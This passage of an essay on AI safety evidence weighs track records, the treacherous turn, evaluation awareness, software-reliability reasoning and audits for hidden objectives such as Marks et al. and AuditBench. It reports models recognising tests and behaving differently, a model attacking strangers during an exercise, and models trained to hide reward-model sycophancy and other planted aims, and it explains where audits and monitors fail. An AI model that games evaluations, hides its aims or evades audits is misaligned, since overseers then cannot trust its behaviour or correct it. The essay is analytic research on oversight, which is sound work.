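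*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples and defeated them all. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and broke six completely and one partly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defeated thirteen more. Defences for language models have a similar record. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) bypassed twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and similar attacks. Most of the twelve had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces jailbreaks against the best-defended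 systems.

Across the four papers, attackers broke 42 of 44 defences at least in part. They chose their targets, and Tramèr and colleagues picked theirs partly to teach other researchers how to test defences, so we shouldn't treat this as the failure rate of all defences. Nicholas Carlini also worked on all four papers, so the results owe a lot to one unusually persistent researcher. But each of these defences had a clean record when it was published, based mainly on attacks its own inventors had thought of.

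A defence tends to fail when an attacker studies how it works and designs an attack specifically for it. Many of the seven that failed in 2018 had only made it hard for standard attacks to calculate which small change to an image would do the most damage. Once the attackers found another way to estimate that, the protection disappeared. One of the two survivors was adversarial training, in which developers attack a model during training and teach it the right answers to the attacks. It gave roughly the partial protection that had been claimed for it.

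The same history is a record of success for one testing method, having outsiders attack a defence with full knowledge of how it works. This record comes close to meeting Laudan's conditions. The method repeatedly found serious faults over eight years, its main rival (letting inventors test their own defences) missed them, and the aim stayed the same throughout. A laboratory with a new defence therefore has good reason to trust a determined outsider's verdict over its own, although one outsider's failure to break the defence doesn't show that it is safe.

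### How often anyone else checks

Outside checks of this kind seem rare in alignment research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a July 2026 pilot study of ten papers on training from human feedback, red teaming, the inner workings of models and robustness. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. The 95% interval for the share of papers that cite such a check is 0 to 27.8%.

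Ten papers is a small sample, and Navaie coded all of them alone. The measure may also be stricter than it sounds, because a paper that introduces a method can hardly cite a replication that hasn't happened yet. Other laboratories have used human feedback many times since Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper, but a count of what papers cite leaves out that later use. Still, the pilot suggests that alignment researchers seldom have anyone outside the team check a claim before they publish it.

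Nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations in earnest. Only the four papers on red teaming and robustness reported worst-case or adversarial results, which are their whole subject. None of the papers on human feedback or models' inner workings reported any.

Navaie also scored eight influential papers, including those that introduced Constitutional AI and the modern form of human feedback, on a scale from 0 (absent) to 2 (met). All eight scored 0 on keeping a structured record of uncertainties and 0 on a measure that covers disclosing conflicts of interest and reporting failures as well as successes. Average scores for independent verification were 0 for red-teaming papers, 0.75 for human feedback and 1 for the remaining two. These averages are low, but they don't support Navaie's statement that independent verification also scored near zero. A second coder scored three of the papers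 and gave the same mark in 83% of cases. A larger study of at least 30 papers with two coders is in progress.

The zero for reporting failures is the most worrying of these results for anyone applying Laudan's rule. If a laboratory tries a method on six models and publishes only the four where it worked, readers will see a perfect record.

Navaie proposes a code of eight principles to make safety claims easier to check, with stricter requirements when the stakes are higher. Researchers would have to label conjectures as conjectures in exploratory papers. Anyone claiming that a method makes catastrophic or deceptive failures less likely would need an independent replication or a hostile test by outsiders. A lottery would decide which important claims outsiders re-examine, so that researchers couldn't steer them towards the claims most likely to hold up. Funders would set aside perhaps 5–10%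 of their safety budgets for attempts at refutation. Navaie doesn't think that any code could certify a system as safe, and accepts that a serious obstacle to adoption is that a laboratory following these rules alone would take on burdens its competitors avoided. There is no evidence yet that papers scoring higher against the code describe methods that work better.

Some outside checking happens by invitation. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk from the company's deployed models was very low but not negligible. They published a review by METR, an independent evaluation group, with the report. Anthropic has since given METR at least eight weeks, with access to staff and transcripts, to investigate the four incidents of 2026.

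### Two readings of the record

Optimists think the record is better than anyone could reasonably have expected. In the late 2010s it was reasonable to fear that a model trained on human ratings would follow its instructions literally and ignore their intention, or cause serious side effects. Fairly simple methods were enough to get good behaviour from a system as capable as GPT-4, though some researchers had expected to need much more elaborate schemes, such as having two AI systems debate each other before a human judge. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that people preferred the answers of a model trained on human feedback to those of a model more than 100 times its size without that training. Training on written principles also worked, even though it relies on a model to judge its own answers.

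Optimists argue that a theory on which everything looks fine until disaster strikes shouldn't gain support when everything looks fine. Suppose human feedback had a 90% chance of producing a well-behaved chatbot under one theory and a 30% chance under a gloomier one. When the chatbot behaves well, the odds of the first theory relative to the second triple. If the chance was 90% under both theories, the odds don't change. Many pessimists say they always expected human feedback to work with chatbots and to fail with systems that understand their own situation and make plans that people can't check. Few people on either side wrote down their odds in advance, so it is difficult to say how much the record so far supports either theory.

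Laudan's rule supports part of the optimistic reading. Human feedback has a good record of getting chatbots to do what their users mean, and it has clearly worked better than leaving the model as it was. It has not been shown to work better than debate and the other elaborate schemes, because no developer has relied on them at a similar scale. AISI's exercise tested a different aim, which was for a persistent agent to leave strangers alone even when its task was hard. Being a pleasant chatbot is at most a small part of that. For this second aim, the record is short and, after the summer of 2026, rather poor. Anthropic's newer models did better than Mythos 5 in the replay, so the looser version of the rule supports whatever changed in their training, but they still did something severely harmful about 30% of the time.

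The pessimistic reading starts from the fact that the record contains only failures that people survived and repaired. For example, AISI noticed suspicious traffic on the morning of 28 July and had stopped every run within an hour. After a failure that nobody could undo, developers might not get another try.

If preventing such a failure is a separate aim, there is no track record to which Laudan's rule can be applied. This removes one reason for confidence but doesn't give a reason to expect disaster, a distinction pessimists sometimes overlook. They could reasonably reply that with stakes this high, lacking a reason for confidence is bad enough.

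Recoverable and unrecoverable failures are less distinct than the pessimistic reading requires. Mythos 5 did little damage in July because a maintainer was suspicious of its code, and AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. With a more trusting maintainer, the same behaviour could have put malicious code on many people's computers. Whether people could recover depended on the circumstances at least as much as on the model, so these failures are also evidence about worse situations. If a model attacks strangers in a low-stakes exercise, we have reason to expect trouble when more is at stake. Good behaviour in the exercise is weaker evidence about those situations, because the model may never have had much to gain by behaving badly.

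## Whether success with today's AI systems carries over to more capable ones

Developers want to use the record from models they have already tested to predict how the same methods will work on a stronger model, which people will use in ways no tester has tried. The prediction can fail because the model is different or because the conditions are. AISI judged from earlier models that open internet access was an acceptable risk, and that judgment turned out to be wrong for Mythos 5. Other such predictions have come true. Researchers first used the modern form of training with human feedback on simulated robots and game-playing programs, and five years later it worked on chatbots.

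### Which past cases to count

Laudan's rule is to judge a method by how it has done before, but it doesn't specify which earlier cases are similar enough to count. Philosophers call this the *reference-class problem*. In a hypothetical example, a laboratory has a new way of training models to refuse dangerous requests. It has worked on all five models so far, without a failure in 10,000 test conversations. After s successes in n cases, the rule of succession puts the probability of success in the next case at (s + 1)/(n + 2). The table applies this formula to four descriptions of the next case. The last row uses the 44 published defences that Carlini and others attacked between 2017 and 2025, two of which survived.

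| What counts as a similar case | Successes so far | Estimated chance of success next time |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation with a model trained this way | 10,000 of 10,000 | 99.99% |
| A model trained this way | 5 of 5 | 86% |
| A model trained this way that can usually recognise a test | no cases yet | 50% |
| A published defence that expert outsiders attack | 2 of 44 | 7% |

All four descriptions could be true of the next model. I wouldn't rely on any of these figures, because the rule gives 50% when there are no data, and the attackers chose which defences to attack. But someone who has to approve a release would reach a different decision depending on which row they used.

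Hans Reichenbach advised judging a case by the narrowest class it belongs to for which there are reliable statistics. This works well when there are many cases. In an example from Salako and Muhammad, engineers assess a car's safety monitor using only the decisions that version 5.2 of the software made in town, by day, on dry roads, at junctions with traffic lights and at 10 to 15 metres per second. That still leaves 50,000 decisions, four of them wrong. An AI laboratory that counted only past models with the same size, data and training as its next model would have no cases to use.

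People also have to decide what counts as the same method, because developers revise their training procedures all the time. The newer version of confession training, for example, gave different results from the first. If every revision counts as a new method, hardly any method has a record longer than one model, but ignoring revisions may mean relying on the record of a procedure that nobody uses any more.

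### Sorting cases by what makes them difficult

In the thesis *How and Why to Localise the Scientific Realism Debate*, Elliott (2023) suggests a less arbitrary way to choose. Elliott examines whether the history of science gives us reason to believe current theories, and concludes that history can show how reliable a single method is against a particular type of difficulty, but not much more.

Elliott lists five types of difficulty. The subject may be inaccessible or unfamiliar, the theories may be conceptually complicated, or the subject may change over time, sometimes because people are studying it. The question may also take a harder form, since explaining an event is usually harder than describing it. These difficulties are largely independent, so success against one is little reason to expect success against another. For instance, microscopes let scientists observe bacteria, but no instrument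 can show them the distant past, so they recreate fossilisation in the laboratory and infer from it how natural fossils formed.

On this approach, people should ask whether the next model presents a new difficulty, rather than how much more capable it is. Human feedback has a good record on tasks where people can tell a good answer from a bad one. A much larger model doing the same tasks presents the same difficulty, so the record should carry over fairly well. But if a slightly larger model writes programs that its judges can't follow, the record is little evidence that human feedback will work on those programs.

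One particular worry is that the subject may react to being studied. Elliott gives the philosopher Ian Hacking's example of multiple personality disorder, which became much more common once the diagnosis was widely known. Language models may react similarly, because their training text can include descriptions of safety tests. A method that has worked only on models without information about how researchers test them has no track record on models that have it.

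Elliott also discusses the philosopher Kyle Stanford's worry about arguments by elimination. Scientists have often accepted a theory after ruling out every rival they could think of, even though the correct theory had not occurred to anyone. Elliott thinks this is most likely in unfamiliar subjects such as quantum physics. An audit that checks a model for every fault on a list also relies on elimination, so it may miss a fault nobody thought to list, especially if the model has new abilities.

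This way of sorting cases works only if people can tell which difficulty they face. Elliott concedes that if people misjudge this often enough, the method might as well be unreliable. Anthropic didn't learn that a security exercise with no permitted solution was a separate difficulty until Mythos 5 had failed one. Finding out whether methods carry over better within Elliott's types than between them would also require counting cases.

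### When good behaviour is evidence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the *treacherous turn*. An AI system with bad aims that understood its situation would behave well while it was weak, because people would otherwise correct it or switch it off. It would turn against them once they could no longer stop it. Until then, its record would look the same as that of a system with good aims.

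Bayes' rule shows how much a good record is worth in such a case. After a model passes a test,

odds that it is safe = earlier odds × (chance that a safe model passes) / (chance that an unsafe model passes).

The chance that a safe model passes is at most 1. If an unsafe model passes with probability q, a pass therefore multiplies the odds of safety by at most 1/q. For someone who starts out thinking that safe and unsafe are equally likely, this gives:

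| Chance q that an unsafe model passes | Most that a pass can multiply the odds of safety | Highest probability of safety after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 53% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |

The treacherous turn is the bottom row, where a pass is no evidence at all.

Running more tests helps only up to a point. Say there is a 20% chance that an unsafe model recognises every test and behaves well in all of them, and that otherwise it passes each test half the time. It then passes n tests in a row with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5ⁿ, which is 0.6 for one test, 0.201 for ten, and never less than 0.2. No number of passes can therefore multiply the odds that a model is safe by more than 5, which would raise someone's confidence from 50% to 83%. To become more confident than that, the laboratory has to learn whether its models recognise the tests.

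Failing a safety test can be informative even when passing it isn't. If safe models pass 99.9% of the time and unsafe models pass 99% of the time, a pass raises the odds that a model is safe by less than 1%, but a failure divides those odds by 10.

A model can make a treacherous turn only if it understands its situation, has goals for the future, and expects good behaviour now to help achieve them. Early chatbots almost certainly didn't meet these conditions, so their good behaviour was not a strategy. Tests of a weak model are therefore good evidence about that model, but it has less in common with the models people worry about. As models become more like those, passing a test becomes weaker evidence of safety, because the good behaviour could be strategic.

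Paul Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepts a good deal of this. Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on human feedback, was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher. He agrees that beyond some level of capability, an AI with almost any motive would perform well in training, because that helps it keep its influence. But he doubts that it could hide how capable it was, because developers train models to do impressive things, and training works against any model that holds back. A system that does something slightly less impressive should therefore appear before one that could overpower people. That would warn people that more dangerous capabilities were coming, although they would still not know the system's motives.

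### Models that recognise tests

*Evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, can push q towards 1. *Measuring alignment eval tells* (Girit, Hariharan and Shor, METR, 2026) used AI agents to investigate 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. It found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the environment looked fake or the task looked like a trap. A model with this ability could behave well in alignment tests and still do its best in capability tests. Its developer would then see the result it hoped for, a strong and apparently well-behaved model.

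GPT-6 Astra's mentions of evaluation in Apollo's tests suggest the same thing, and awareness of being tested may also explain why newer Claude models did better in AISI's replayed exercise. These observations are hard to interpret because a model can detect a test without mentioning it, or mention it without behaving differently.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. Mythos 5 attacked people while reasoning that they were simulated. If a model behaves worse when it thinks a situation is simulated, tests will make it look worse than it is. We therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by marking every good result down by the same amount.

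We can no longer compare generations of models by their failure rates, because a falling rate may only mean that models have become better at spotting tests. More realistic tests should help, since models often recognize a test by its fake-looking environment. OpenAI has taken a sensible step in that direction by using past coding tasks from its own staff.

### The first critical attempt

In an online comment, Yudkowsky (2016) worried that his disagreement with a more optimistic researcher might not be "testable before the mission-critical stage". He thought that faults in simple learning systems might well disappear as the systems got better at prediction, but that the world might end first. He is now most closely associated with the claim that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, meaning the first time a failure would be impossible to undo.

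Christiano thinks Yudkowsky often conflates this with a second claim, that people can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before the critical try. Christiano accepts the first claim but rejects the second. Researchers have small-scale models of alignment failures to experiment on, and standards for understanding an AI model's inner workings that they can't yet meet. He worries that nothing forces developers to solve the problem, because they can probably build valuable products without solving it. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not so much harder for science. He still expects people to depend unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the biggest questions.

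This seems right to me about what people can learn, but someone still has to argue that the critical attempt will resemble the earlier ones, which people could recover from.

By 2021 there was also a more general argument that alignment researchers couldn't test their ideas in the usual ways on the systems they were most worried about, because nobody had built one. They couldn't check a theory's predictions, as scientists do, or try a design, see how it fails and fix it, as engineers do. They could experiment on the language models of the day, but only as stand-ins. Such an experiment is useful if the stand-in resembles the more capable system in the right way, and the experiment can't establish that by itself. On this view, researchers should keep experimenting but should not give a successful experiment as much weight as it would have in an ordinary science.

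Researchers can now do some of what they couldn't in 2021. They can watch models recognise tests, continue sabotage and attack strangers in pursuit of a task. They can also try a remedy and see whether the next model does better, as Anthropic did after Mythos 5. For these problems, alignment research has become much more like ordinary engineering. The argument from 2021 now applies to less of the field, but it still applies where the most is at stake, to systems whose work people can't check and whose failures they couldn't undo.

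### Moving in small steps

Yudkowsky expects methods to fail when AI jumps from low to high intelligence. Christiano replies that developers don't need to make such a jump because they can keep training their models as capability gradually rises. If each step is small, a method that stops working should at first fail in small ways that people can correct.

Christiano compares training to animal breeding. He thinks that if people had bred humans for friendliness, those humans would quite likely be friendly across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of them carefully continued the breeding, it might fail only at abilities far beyond those of present humans. His conclusion is tentative, and he offers breeding mainly as a better analogy than natural selection, which nobody directed.

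Results from small models often extend to larger ones. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its *loss* measures how badly it predicts. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after this stage. This is encouraging, but loss is a much simpler quantity than honesty, and a model has no obvious way to make its loss look better by noticing that it's being measured.

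Each new generation of models also tests predictions made from the last one. Before training a model, a developer could write down how often it expects the model to fail each safety test, then compare the forecast with the results. After a few generations, these comparisons would form a record of how well success with one generation carries over to the next. The results so far would make a mixed record, since both OpenAI and Anthropic followed a good model with a worse one in 2026.

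Small increases in capability can add up to a large risk that a safety method fails. If each increase has a 5% chance of breaking the method, it has only about a 60% chance of still working after ten. Correcting the method after every increase would improve those odds a lot, provided that somebody notices when it has failed. In a treacherous turn, nobody notices, because the model behaves well until it has something to gain from misbehaving. Ten successful forecasts about models with nothing to gain would not show that the method works on the first model that has something to gain.

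### How quickly a record goes out of date

The size of the steps depends on how fast AI is improving. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI's pretraining losses for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses these losses for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

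Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a method's results hold for any model whose loss is at most 0.022 below that of the models tested. The results would have held for a year at the old rate but would hold for only about seven weeks at the new one, so a three-month study would be out of date before it was finished. If developers keep releasing models at the same intervals, each step is also seven times as large, which weakens the reply that steps are small.

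However, nobody has shown that carry-over depends on loss. Kaplan points out that loss doesn't measure the effects of the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and to be helpful, honest and harmless. Two models with the same loss could therefore behave very differently, and a change in the second stage could make a safety record obsolete without changing the loss.

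The acceleration may also be temporary. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the gains from two years of ordinary research then arrived all at once. If so, the pace should slow again. But whatever caused the jump, methods tested before February still had to work on the models that came after it. Measures other than loss have also sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributes it to reasoning models.

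### What a new version inherits from the old one

Reliability engineers face a similar problem whenever someone updates software. The strictest answer is the "proven in use" guidance in IEC 61508, an international safety standard. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains that nearly 500,000 hours without a failure can give 99% confidence that software fails no more than once in 100,000 hours, the lowest level of reliability the standard recognises for critical hardware. But the software version must not change during that time, the conditions must exactly match the intended use, and the engineers must be certain to detect any failure. Engineers can't relax these requirements slightly and accept slightly less confidence, because software has many points where a tiny change in input produces completely different behaviour.

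By this standard, none of a language model's track record carries over to its successor. The standard is too strict to be much use because it treats a small update the same as a completely new system.

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) develops a middle position that starts from an assessor's confidence that the new system is no worse than the old one. Regulators already use informal versions of this idea. In the United States, makers of a medical device can get simplified approval by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one on the market. French law requires changes to a railway to leave it at least as safe as before.

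Suppose the assessor knows that the old system fails with probability p on each demand, and has confidence c that the new one is no worse. In the worst case, the new system is exactly as bad as the old one with probability c and otherwise always fails. Its chance of failing on the first demand is then

cp + (1 − c) = 1 − c(1 − p).

If p is one in 1,000 and c is 90%, this comes to about one in ten. The old system's excellent record hardly matters, because nearly all the risk comes from the 10% chance that the new system is worse.

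Even a few tests of the new system can greatly lower the worst-case chance that it fails on the next demand. In one of the paper's examples, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. After the new system passes ten tests, that worst-case chance is about one in 200, and after 1,000 passes it is just over one in 1,000. More passes can't bring it below one in 1,000 unless the assessor also has some confidence that the old system fails much less often than that. If she thinks it 50% likely that the old system never fails, 10,000 passes lower the chance to about one in 27,000.

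More data on the old system can't replace tests of the new one. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* gives an example in which a self-driving system has passed 200 scenarios in a new setting. Adding 1,000 passes from the old setting raises the assessor's confidence that the system meets the safety target from 84% to 90%, but further passes add little. The remaining doubt is mostly about whether the old setting is a good guide to the new one, and more driving in the old setting can't resolve that.

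Even an assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one can be too optimistic. She might start with her beliefs about the old system's failure rate and update them as the new one passes tests. Littlewood and colleagues prove that this seemingly cautious method can understate the new system's failure rate. The new system may be no better than the old one if the old one was very good, and may have improved just enough to pass the tests if the old one was bad. Passing the tests is then weaker evidence of reliability than the method assumes. In one of their examples, the old system has an expected failure rate of about one in 1,000, and the new one passes 100,000 demands. The method gives the new system a failure rate of about one in 112,000, but the worst case is about one in 38,000.

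For AI models, c, the probability that a new version is no worse than the last, is the hardest number to justify. The paper suggests 50% as a cautious value because programmers who try to fix a bug succeed more often than they make things worse. But a new AI model is a much bigger change than a bug fix, and recent releases give no reason to assume that the next one will be no worse. Even if it fails less often, it may do more damage when it does fail.

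The same mathematics applies when an old system moves to a new environment. The Ariane 5 rocket reused the inertial platform of Ariane 4, on the mistaken belief that the new rocket's flights would place no greater demands on it. Ariane 5 exploded on its first flight in 1996.

When a new AI model is more capable, people usually give it harder jobs and more access, so both the model and its job change. An assessor can rely on the old model's record only if she believes that the new model is no worse and that its new job is no harder. If she is 90% sure of each, she may be only 80% sure of both. Before anyone tests the new model in its new job, its worst-case chance of failure is then about one in five, even if the old model failed only once in 1,000 demands.

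## Testing a method on problems whose answer is known

People can judge a method that has no track record by testing it on problems that have already been solved. Scientists test new instruments the same way.

### How a new instrument earns trust

Allan Franklin, a physicist who turned to the history and philosophy of experiments, described in *The Neglect of Experiment* (1986) and later works how physicists argue that a result is real. They often begin by reproducing a known result. For example, physicists measured the wavelengths of light that hydrogen gas gives off long ago, so someone who builds a new kind of spectrometer, which separates light by wavelength, can try it on hydrogen first. If it shows the known wavelengths, it is more reasonable to trust it on a substance that nobody has measured.

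Experimenters can also test a method by checking whether it detects something they added themselves. Chemists who measured how organic substances absorb infrared light sometimes had to mix the sample with oil. They knew the oil's absorption pattern, so if it didn't show up in the results, something was wrong with the instrument. In September 2010, a few of the physicists who run the LIGO and Virgo gravitational-wave detectors set a stricter test by secretly adding a fake signal to the equipment. Their colleagues found it, analysed it for months and drafted a paper announcing the discovery before learning from a sealed envelope that the signal was fake. They had done less well in 2007, when they noticed a fake signal but did not consider it strong enough to report as a detection.

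Another argument for trusting a result is that independent instruments agree on it. Ian Hacking gave the example of small dense bodies in blood platelets, which biologists saw with an electron microscope and then with a fluorescence microscope. The two microscopes work on different physical principles, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if both produced the same false spots in the same places. Agreement would be weaker evidence if the microscopes shared a defect, because that defect could easily produce the same false spots in both.

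### Galileo's telescope on Earth and in the sky

Galileo could test his telescope on things people could check for themselves. In August 1609 he took Venetian senators up the bell tower of St Mark's and showed them ships that would not be visible to the naked eye for about two more hours. At a banquet in Rome in April 1611, guests on a hill used a telescope to read an inscription on a building about three miles away. They also looked at Jupiter, where Galileo had reported four moons that nobody could visit to confirm.

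Some of Galileo's contemporaries doubted that the telescope could be trusted on Jupiter just because it worked on ships and inscriptions. Martin Horky, who tried the telescope in Bologna in 1610, wrote to Johannes Kepler that it worked wonderfully on earthly things but was misleading when pointed at the sky, where it made some single stars look double. Paul Feyerabend took up the complaint in *Against Method* (1975), arguing that people can recognise a ship through a bad lens because they know what ships look like, but that they had no such knowledge of planets. Many scholars of Galileo's time also thought that the heavens were made of a different kind of matter from the Earth.

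Galileo therefore needed evidence from the sky too. The points of light near Jupiter changed position from night to night but stayed close to the planet. Franklin argues that a primitive telescope might well produce stray spots, but would hardly produce ones that move and undergo eclipses like the moons of a small planetary system. Kepler borrowed one of Galileo's telescopes to check the observations, and had his companions separately draw what they saw before comparing their drawings. By the end of 1610, Jesuit astronomers in Rome had seen the moons through telescopes that Galileo hadn't made.

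Galileo still misread Saturn through the telescope, describing it in 1610 as three bodies in a row. The telescope was too weak to show the ring, which Christiaan Huygens identified in the 1650s. Galileo could not have anticipated this error from the inscription or Jupiter's moons, because nothing he had tested the telescope on was shaped like Saturn and its ring.

### Collins's objection and Franklin's reply

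The sociologist Harry Collins argued in *Changing Order* (1985) that checks like these often can't settle a dispute at the edge of knowledge. His main case was Joseph Weber, who reported in 1969 that large aluminium bars about 1,000 kilometres apart had vibrated together as gravitational waves passed. Other groups built detectors and found nothing. To judge their detectors, physicists needed to know whether a good one would find waves, but they needed a good detector to find that out. Collins called this the *experimenters' regress*, and he thought scientists escape it through social negotiation rather than evidence.

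Testing a method on a planted signal doesn't obviously help, because the test assumes that the planted signal resembles a real one. Weber's critics sent artificial pulses into the detector bars and found that their way of processing the data detected the pulses much better than his did. Weber answered that real gravitational waves might have a different shape.

Franklin replied that the physicists had reasons that did not depend on knowing beforehand whether the waves existed. Critics reanalysed their data with Weber's own procedure, in case he was right about the signal's shape, and still found nothing. Weber had also reported simultaneous signals in his detector and another group's, but a time-zone mix-up meant he was comparing recordings made about four hours apart, so his procedure had found a signal where there could not have been one. Franklin accepts that the artificial pulses weren't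 decisive by themselves, but thinks that together with the other evidence they justified rejecting Weber's claim.

Franklin seems right about how the dispute ended, but Collins identified an assumption behind every such test, which is that the known case is similar enough to the unknown one. Nobody worries about this when testing a spectrometer on hydrogen, because hydrogen light differs only in wavelength from the light the spectrometer will measure next. It is a serious worry for safety researchers who plant a flaw in an AI model to test whether they could detect a natural one.

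### The hidden aim that three teams found

Later audits build on an experiment by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They wanted to give a model the aim of getting high scores from its reward model, the program that scores answers during training, whether or not users benefited. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 odd preferences that reward models supposedly have, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to satisfy 47 of these preferences. The model also satisfied the other five, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim rather than 47 separate habits. Finally, they trained it not to reveal the aim when asked.

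Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. Three had its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed.

The successful teams provoked odd behaviour, examined the model's internal activity and searched the training data, which contained documents describing the preferences the model was exploiting. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so its failure doesn't show which mattered more. *AuditBench* notes that conversation alone was also not enough in a later exercise with models that deliberately underperformed.

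This is good evidence that auditors with full access can find at least one well-hidden aim. It is weaker evidence about natural flaws, because a model that picks up a bad aim by accident probably won't have been trained on documents that describe it. All four teams also examined the same model, so their results count as only one sample for estimating how often audits succeed on different models.

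### Audits of many models

*AuditBench* provides a larger sample, with 56 versions of the same language model, Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. An AI model investigates each version 16 times with each tool. It submits ten guesses per run, and the run counts as a success if any guess is right.

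| What the investigator could use | Runs that found the hidden behaviour |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a second AI model that writes many openings of ordinary text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus reports from an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus a change to the target's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

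Adding a tool sometimes made the investigator worse. One tool altered the target's internal activity to promote honesty, but this often produced false confessions, which the investigator wasted time pursuing. The investigator never tried a simpler text-continuation tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. So a tool that reveals a flaw in a demonstration may add nothing to a full audit.

How the researchers planted a behaviour mattered about as much as the choice of tool. They trained some models on documents describing the behaviour and others on conversations demonstrating it, then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% on the hardest. The best tool in the table found 86.6% of the behaviours on the easiest combination but gave little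 or no advantage on the hardest, so a researcher who tested it only on the easiest would have thought it excellent.

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an audit wrongly flags a sound model. A run can also include nine wrong guesses and still count as successful. A developer needs to know both how often an audit catches flawed models and how often it flags sound ones. Suppose an audit catches 58% of flawed models and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, and 50 models in every 1,000 are flawed. It would raise 124 alarms, 29 of them genuine. Among the 876 models it cleared, 21 would still be flawed, so a clean audit would lower the chance of a flaw from 5% to 2.4%, which is useful but far from a guarantee. If the audit flagged half of all sound models instead, fewer than one alarm in 17 would be genuine, and a developer would be tempted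 to ignore them.

Researchers may also be wrong about the supposedly known answer. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models built on Qwen3-14B before using them to test a new detection method. To qualify, a model had to show its documented behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model. Only seven qualified. If an auditor finds nothing in one of the other six, the model may have had little hidden behaviour to find.

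The new method worked on all seven, which is encouraging. But a method that finds only two thirds of such behaviours would still find all seven about 6% of the time. The screening also removed the models whose behaviour was faint, and a flaw that arises naturally might well be faint.

Independence is as important for audits as it was for microscopes. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) reports an experiment in which Fornasiere and colleagues built two oracles from models that already had an odd fixation, one on Italian food and the other on military submarines. Each oracle was good at detecting the other's fixation but tended to miss its own. The pattern recurred with 20 models that each had a secret word.

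Developers who audit a new model with tools made from that model risk missing the flaws the tools inherited. If two audits each miss 42% of flawed models, together they miss about 18% when their errors are independent, but still 42% when they both miss the same models.

### When a pass counts as evidence

The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues, most fully in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), that a result supports a claim only if the claim has passed a *severe* test, which is one the claim would probably have failed if it were false. For example, a silent smoke alarm is evidence that there is no fire only if the alarm would probably have sounded during one.

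How severe a test is depends on the claim being tested. Suppose auditors look for planted aims in ten models and find all ten. A method that finds only half of such aims would have missed at least one 99.9% of the time, so the claim that the auditors' method finds more than half has passed a severe test. A method that finds 80% would have missed at least one 89% of the time, so the test is still fairly severe for the claim that theirs finds more than 80%. But a method that finds 95% would have missed at least one only 40% of the time, so finding all ten is poor evidence that theirs finds more than 95%.

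By this standard, the success of three teams in the 2025 experiment is more impressive because the fourth team failed, which shows that the aim wasn't trivially easy to find. Training the AuditBench models not to confess also made the test more severe. Many of them originally admitted their behaviour when asked directly, so without that training, a method that finds only what a model will freely admit would have passed. A behavioural test is not severe if the model can recognise tests, because a badly flawed model might also pass.

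Navaie adopts Mayo's standard for AI safety, treating safety claims as conjectures that must survive severe tests. He adds that an apparent pass may be evidence of deception, which goes too far as a general rule. A pass makes deception more likely only if deceptive models pass more often than the alternatives. They may pass more often than openly misbehaving models, but they are unlikely to pass more often than sound ones.

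Colin Howson and other Bayesian philosophers object that severity leaves out how plausible the claim was before the test. That plausibility matters here as much as it does for a long run of successes. The criticism is fair against anyone who reads severity as the probability that the claim is true, but Mayo says that reading is wrong. People making a release decision need both a test that a faulty method would probably fail and some idea of how common faulty methods are.

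### Automated researchers and ten measurable failures

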